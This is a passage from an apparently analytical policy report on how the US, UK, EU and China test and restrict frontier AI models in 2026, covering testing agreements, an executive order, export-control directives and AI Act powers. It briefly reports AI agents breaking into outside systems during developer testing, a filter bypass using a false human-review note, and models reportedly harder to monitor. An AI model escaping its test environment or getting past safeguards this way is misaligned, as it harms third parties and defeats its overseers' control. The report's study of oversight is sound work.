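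Anthropic described similar results the same day. Government testers had found that they could get harmful material past its filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Another of their attacks led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that one flaw. Anthropic credited CAISI and the British institute together, so CAISI's share of the work is unclear. Both companies had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works, but their accounts are specific, and a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products.

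These results came from months of contact. CAISI saw ChatGPT Agent early but attacked it mainly after its release. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can yield more than a single test before launch. If so, a law that guaranteed only a few weeks with each new model would leave out part of what the voluntary agreements provide.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that these now "reflect updated MOUs". Microsoft announced in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it had signed an agreement with the British institute at the same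 time.

All five agreements cover testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Like the British count, the total includes tests of models already on the market, and CAISI did not list the models or say how many it had tested before release.

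The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. In 2025 Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead only unclassified evaluations. In principle, a weapons scientist at a national laboratory could now ask a model a real weapons question, whereas the British testers had used a harmless substitute. CAISI did not say whether anyone had done so.

This is a strong record for a voluntary system. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although that description leaves out Meta. No law required the developers to sign, but they handed over unprotected versions of their most valuable products. Congress would probably have needed years to write a law requiring equally deep access. OpenAI has since called for a stronger CAISI to lead federal testing of the most advanced systems.

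The timing makes it harder to know how freely the companies agreed. A day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. An executive order followed in June. Fear of compulsion cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies had presumably been negotiating for longer than a day and two of them had signed agreements in 2024 under a different president. But a company that expected a mandate had an obvious reason to volunteer first.

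### What CAISI could not do

CAISI had no permanent basis in law. Some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May 2026. Lutnick had changed its name and priorities by announcement, and a later secretary could do the same or close it.

Like the British institute, CAISI had no power to delay a release. It said the purpose of sharing information was "driving voluntary product improvements".

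It also did not have to publish anything. Without a list of the tested models, an outsider could not tell whether a company had submitted its most dangerous model or only its safer ones, or had launched a model against advice. The companies' own posts fill some of the gap, but the companies choose what to include.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, which he held for only four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk.

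*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a milder account from a department official, who said it had simply decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still being brought on board at the time. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was also resigning, after three months. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head.

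There is no public sign that the tests suffered. Anthropic's agreement survived its quarrel with the Pentagon, which suggests that the technical staff had some protection from politics. The episode still raises a concern about staffing. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for the developers. If a dispute with one company can disqualify its former employees, CAISI has fewer qualified people to choose from, and a researcher who would have to give up shares in a developer to join CAISI has good reason to hesitate.

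## The American order of June 2026 and the pressure behind a voluntary system

In early May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review of new models, but it was unclear which law would let the president impose one. The order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June avoided the question by making the review voluntary. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law in a way that took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

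### Whether the president could compel testing

In *Kicking the Tires*, published on 5 May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president probably had no power to make companies submit their models. Dean Ball had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Kevin Frazier runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. They considered three statutes and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934. They thought courts would reject the stretched readings needed to justify a review of American companies.

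Ball and Frazier took the Defense Production Act of 1950 more seriously, because President Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require testing of AI models. Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025. Title I lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work, and Title III lets him subsidise the production of critical materials. Neither has much to do with testing models. Title VII is more relevant because it lets the government gather information from companies and inspect their books, records and property. But officials normally use it to look for weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier doubted that it could support compulsory vetting of a model with no direct link to a particular defence effort.

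Ball and Frazier called their review preliminary, and a court might read the inspection power more broadly. Their proposal didn't depend on how a court would read it. Companies would let CAISI test a model for two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger of cyberattacks, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and businesses repair their systems. Ball and Frazier thought companies would agree in order to avoid blame for an attack and to keep a compulsory system "off the table".

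They did not discuss export controls, which give the government no right to test a model. What happened in June therefore does not refute the argument about compulsory vetting, but the argument matters less than it had seemed, because the government could restrict a model without the power to test it.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, worried that the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web reported that this draft included a mandatory 90-day review, while CNN's reporting, relayed by Open Magazine's *Trump Administration Eyes Government Screening of Frontier AI Models Ahead of Launch*, described a voluntary one.

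*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the signed order, applies to "covered frontier models". Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model counts as covered. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether each model is covered. The order mentions no other danger in this test, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

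The order sets out a voluntary process for developers:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

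The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and has no minimum, so a company that gave officials two days would still comply. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, recommended at least 20 business days for even the shallowest level of access.

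Developers cannot look up whether a model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised developers whose models have significant cyber capabilities to expect to ask the government whether they are covered. The firm also noted that the order does not define "trusted partners".

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from claiming a licensing power under Section 3, but it does not ban licensing under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves the powers those laws give them. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. A company that thought the government had in effect created a licensing requirement could not sue for a breach of the order, though it could still argue that officials had exceeded their powers under a statute.

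### CAISI's reduced role

The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST, and does not mention CAISI. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried it out. CAISI kept testing models internally. In May, White House officials had already made CAISI take down its announcement of the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers.

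By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had some part in the review process. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was publishing no research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

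Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. Testers whose results go straight to the White House may well have more effect on a release, but without published reports outsiders can't check whether the decision followed the results.

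### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day it met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They were not allowed to scan or photograph the final document, so they were working largely from memory, Axios found.

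The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order. The framework is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a covered model when they made one. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would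 take part in the review.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, they asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This makes the results a better guide to what the public will get, and partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that small changes can make a test out of date. But it also makes the review start late. The models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so during the developers' own testing, so a review just before release could not have helped. Axios reported that the framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

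### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' sources, it also states that nothing in it restricts such models after their release. Sources told the Daily Signal that the administration could include them later.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release is more valuable for open models. The best argument for the exclusion is the practical one that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to submit them to the NSA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted the overlap between open and Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), where some experts worried that American companies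 would face delays that their Chinese competitors would not.

That worry would apply less to an American open model, which the government could ask to see on the same voluntary terms as any other. For now, the size of the gap depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. The Chinese model Kimi K3 still lagged behind them in the British and American tests of July.

### Criticism of the secrecy

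Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August to ask which agencies would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

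More than a month later, the framework was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one had taken place. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had asked the White House to publish the framework, told CBS that the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive", which is hard to check without the results.

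Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that outsiders cannot judge whether the benchmarks are good or relevant, and cannot see who helped to write the rules. Keeping the benchmarks secret is defensible because attackers could use them too, but it is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the rules on confidentiality, how long a review lasts or how to appeal. Smaller developers need these rules to plan a release, and Fortune reported that they were unhappy about being shut out.

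The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) addresses a problem that would remain even if the White House published everything except the benchmark. The NSA's director has a leading part in setting the standard and then decides whether each model meets it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation suggests giving an assessment role to research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

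This is a sensible way to get outside checks without publishing the tests. The Federation acknowledges that it would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. Time may be the bigger difficulty if the centres have to assess individual models, since the review lasts at most 30 days.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

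The strongest evidence about how voluntary the system is predates the framework. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model, and Fable 5 was a related model meant to give the public similar abilities with strong safeguards. On 12 June, shortly after their release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

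The letter did not detail the security concern. According to public reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was serious. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

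Anthropic reported that the American government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the directive cannot have been a punishment for withholding the model from testers. Other developers could conclude that cooperating before release did not protect a company from losing its market afterwards.

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*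 notes that the department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China.

Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export controls, found several weaknesses in the legal case:

- The department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
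- Anthropic's customers used the models remotely and received no copy. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that remote use of software is not an export.
- Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.
- The regulation concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

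The department's own opinions on remote access seem the most damaging of these. But Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

The decision was also unusually centralised. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The directive also conflicted with another of Trump's policies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the administration was running a programme to sell American AI systems to allies while keeping all foreigners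 away from one of the best.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* put the number at around 100 organisations. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

In return, according to a letter from Lutnick described by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments. Since then, Anthropic's cooperation has been voluntary only in a weak sense. No law requires it to submit its next model for testing, but Lutnick has already shown that he can stop it from doing business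 with foreign customers.

### The requests to OpenAI

While the restrictions on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch, and he had told staff that the restricted release was not OpenAI's preferred long-term arrangement. The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July, and the general release followed the next day.

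A source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with the administration before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos. So the directive does not explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, but it must have affected how Altman heard the request. He discussed the release with Lutnick twelve days after the letter to Anthropic, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Although a company can refuse such a request, OpenAI had just seen what the department could do to a competitor that had cooperated.

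The delay set OpenAI back less than two weeks. Google also gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised cybersecurity model it announced on 21 July, with no public sign of a dispute.

### Approval of the partner lists

Before the summer, the developers themselves decided who could use their most dangerous models ahead of the public. Anthropic did so through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through its Daybreak programme. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would have to approve both companies' lists of early users. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the approval would run through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

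A White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI ..." and that participation is voluntary. That may be narrowly true, because approving a list of early users is different from approving a public release. But when only selected partners can use a model, approving the list effectively means approving the release. The reported arrangement also goes further than the order, in which Trump told officials to "collaborate" with developers on choosing partners.

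CNBC's report warrants some caution because it rests on two anonymous sources and concerns a programme that had only just begun. Quartz (2026) reported the story more carefully, as a move towards control that the new body would exercise in future. The request about GPT-5.6 still makes CNBC's report plausible, because three weeks earlier Axios had described OpenAI's partners as government-approved.

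*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The term fits the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, since OpenAI waited for the government's consent before a general release. It describes the whole system less well, because no rule requires a developer to wait, the framework leaves out open models, and companies with less advanced systems will probably never have to deal with it. The think tank's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests also goes beyond the evidence, given how much testing Anthropic had allowed.

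Its criticism of the procedure is more convincing. A normal licence comes with published criteria, a decision deadline and a right to appeal, and the developers have none of these. The think tank imagines an administration that secretly approves one political party's committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the other's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent or reveal it. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure and court review. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

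### What binds a company that declines

A company that refuses to take part breaks no law. The order contains no penalty and gives officials no right to demand the model or any documents about it. The public might never learn of the refusal.

The risk comes from powers that the government has for other purposes. The Commerce Department could send another letter like the one to Anthropic, which would hurt any developer with foreign customers or staff. The letter would give the company a strong reason to offer testers its model, though it would not itself give them access. A court could remove this threat by ruling that remote use of a model is not an export. Until one does, a developer would have to risk a shutdown to find out whether the department is right.

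Federal contracts and research money are another source of pressure. Campus Technology notes that if agencies expected their suppliers to participate, leading developers might have little commercial choice but to take part, although the administration has not confirmed any such condition. Private customers could have a similar effect. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs a compliance software company, predicted in PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* that once one bank asks whether a model had federal testing, every supplier will face the same question.

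These pressures are strongest for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which sells closed models worldwide and wants government business. A developer that publishes its weights is outside the framework.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press and Forbes reported that month that the Accord provides for internal controls, a committee of each company's board, and an external auditor. The deadline for hiring the auditors is 31 December 2026.

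None of these measures gives government testers access to a model. An auditor could still help them, for instance by checking that a company sends the government the same model it later sells, or that it reports the results of its own tests. How much an auditor helps would depend on what it is allowed to see and who receives its reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). He said he would appoint someone to oversee it. *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*, the Peruvian newspaper Gestión's account of later Associated Press reporting, notes that the administration had still not explained how it would check that the companies kept their promises. A signatory that has no auditor by the end of the year will have broken a public promise to the president but will face no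 legal penalty under the Accord.

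## Laws that compel access: the European Union and China

The European Commission has a legal right of access, whereas British and American testers depend on agreements that a company can leave. Under the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, order it off the European market and fine its developer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and by early December the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information. China has had a compulsory system since 2023, but it mainly checks chatbots for forbidden content.

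### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act puts its duties on "providers", the companies that place models on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

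The Act reserves its safety duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The European Commission has providers notify the AI Office of these models through EU SEND, a secure platform. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers must also evaluate the models (including by simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack.

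All of this still applies to a model with systemic risk if its weights are published, whereas the American framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This delay matters less each month, since few companies still compete with models released before the duties began.

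### Article 91: information requests

Under the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission's first power is to request the documents a provider already has to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

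Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of fines for wrong or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Commission labels its first requests "Simple request for information", which causes some confusion about whether a company has to reply. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model, although a misleading reply can bring a fine. A provider that doesn't respond to a request about a model itself risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

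### Article 92: evaluations

The second power is to evaluate the model itself, and the European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office can test a model to check whether its provider is complying, if the provider's answers under Article 91 were not enough. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

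The article mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That left open how deep the access could go, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settled the question generously. The Commission can ask for:

- the model weights
- the computers on which the model runs
- the means to inspect and change the model's state while using it
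- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the tests. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and order the provider to stop logging the tests where this protects their integrity and confidentiality.

On paper, this is far more than Britain obtained in 2023. The Commission would also find it hard to confirm that a company had stopped logging, but the company would risk a fine if it lied.

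The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot routinely demand the weights of every model. More importantly, the AI Office can test a model under Article 92 only if it has one of the two grounds and makes a separate request, whereas the American memoranda provide for access to each major new model. The second ground is probably broad enough for the office to test most leading models, if it had the staff.

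The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluations. In judging their independence, it must consider any contract they had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could exclude some of the most experienced private evaluators, because AI developers are their main clients. A provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

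### Articles 93 and 101: corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

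The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission makes a prima facie finding that a provider has infringed the Act, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This still falls well short of licensing, because developers are free to launch a model unless the Commission intervenes.

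Article 101 backs these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model, as well as for failing in its safety duties. The 7% fines mentioned in some news reports are for practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

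Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

A large developer could afford a single fine of 3% of its turnover. Losing the European market would probably cost it much more, so the power to withdraw a model from the market is the stronger threat.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Reports differ on whether the Commission can test a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that it can. But Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. The New York Times described the exemption similarly, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

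The Commission can keep a model off the market only after finding an infringement, and a company whose model is still exempt will usually not have infringed anything. This power therefore supports Stan less than it might seem to. The safer reading is that the Commission cannot demand an unreleased model simply because it wants to test it, though it can act on the day of the launch.

This gap became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. Legal experts told Euronews that the Act did not apply to tests of this kind. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said instead that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment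 and affects the EU market.

The official's position makes sense as policy, because a test that harms outsiders is no longer just a test. It is harder to reconcile with a law about placing models on the market, because a company whose agent escapes has not offered anyone a product. The Commission would have a stronger case if one of the models involved was already on sale in Europe. No court has ruled on the question, and Punto Informatico expects the broad reading to lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

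Even on the official's reading, a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without giving the Commission a clear right to see it, as long as nothing escapes.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes the safety duties in general terms. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, that explains how companies can meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

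Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a new model on the market. In it they describe the model, the risks they assessed and the precautions they took, and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the launch. The Code therefore gives officials information about the model close to its release, but not the model itself.

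Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations can do this work. The developer chooses the evaluators, which may be private firms, so the commitment does not guarantee that a government tester sees the model.

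The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, writes that the office expects such a company to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The company must show that its own methods satisfy the law, while a signatory can point to the Code.

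This difference could cause a dispute over outside testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Arab48's list of duties from the Commission's guidelines includes evaluations and simulated attacks and does not mention outside experts. A company that had not signed could argue that thorough tests by its own staff are enough.

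### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office received some information before it had the power to demand it. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the hacking incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

The first formal requests followed in late August. Mondaq dates them to August 29 and Mätzler to August 24. August 24 is almost certainly right, because Euractiv reported the requests on August 26 in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

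The AI Office sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, because they had not published the required summaries and had not joined informal talks. Several news reports merged the two and gave the impression that 30 companies were under scrutiny for safety. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48.

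In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for the providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was then still building its own secure environments for testing models. Its right to demand access therefore began before it had a suitable place to use the deepest forms of access, although it could presumably have tested a model through an API or on the developer's premises.

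Virkkunen met the scientific panel on 9 October. A few days later, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who had received the requests. The subjects she listed match those in the August letters, so she was probably describing those letters and not a new round. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

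The AI Office sent the two companies a new round of questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them, which ones had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered the earlier questions and had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

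Her remark points to a weakness in any system based on information requests. The Commission can fine a company for hiding an incident, but it can't obtain a report of an incident the company hasn't noticed. Direct tests wouldn't reveal past incidents either, though they could show how easily a model escapes its restrictions.

Virkkunen said that investigations could follow the requests. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and it makes sense to read the answers to the requests before demanding access to a model. The pace still drew criticism. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In November the Future Society and two other civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart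 Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations, which the EU cannot yet check well.

Staffing is part of the reason. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and about 40 in the autumn. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may prove the best way to learn about incidents that companies have not reported.

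### How the EU got access to Mythos

Mythos is the clearest case so far of a dangerous model that European officials badly wanted to see. Anthropic previewed it in April 2026 to selected partners and the British institute.

By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos, while OpenAI had offered its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had actually requested Mythos.

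Late that month Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 1 June the Commission welcomed this as "potential future access" (CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*). The two sides then argued about the terms, including how much of European computer systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model (Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*). The American restrictions on foreign users in June complicated the talks further.

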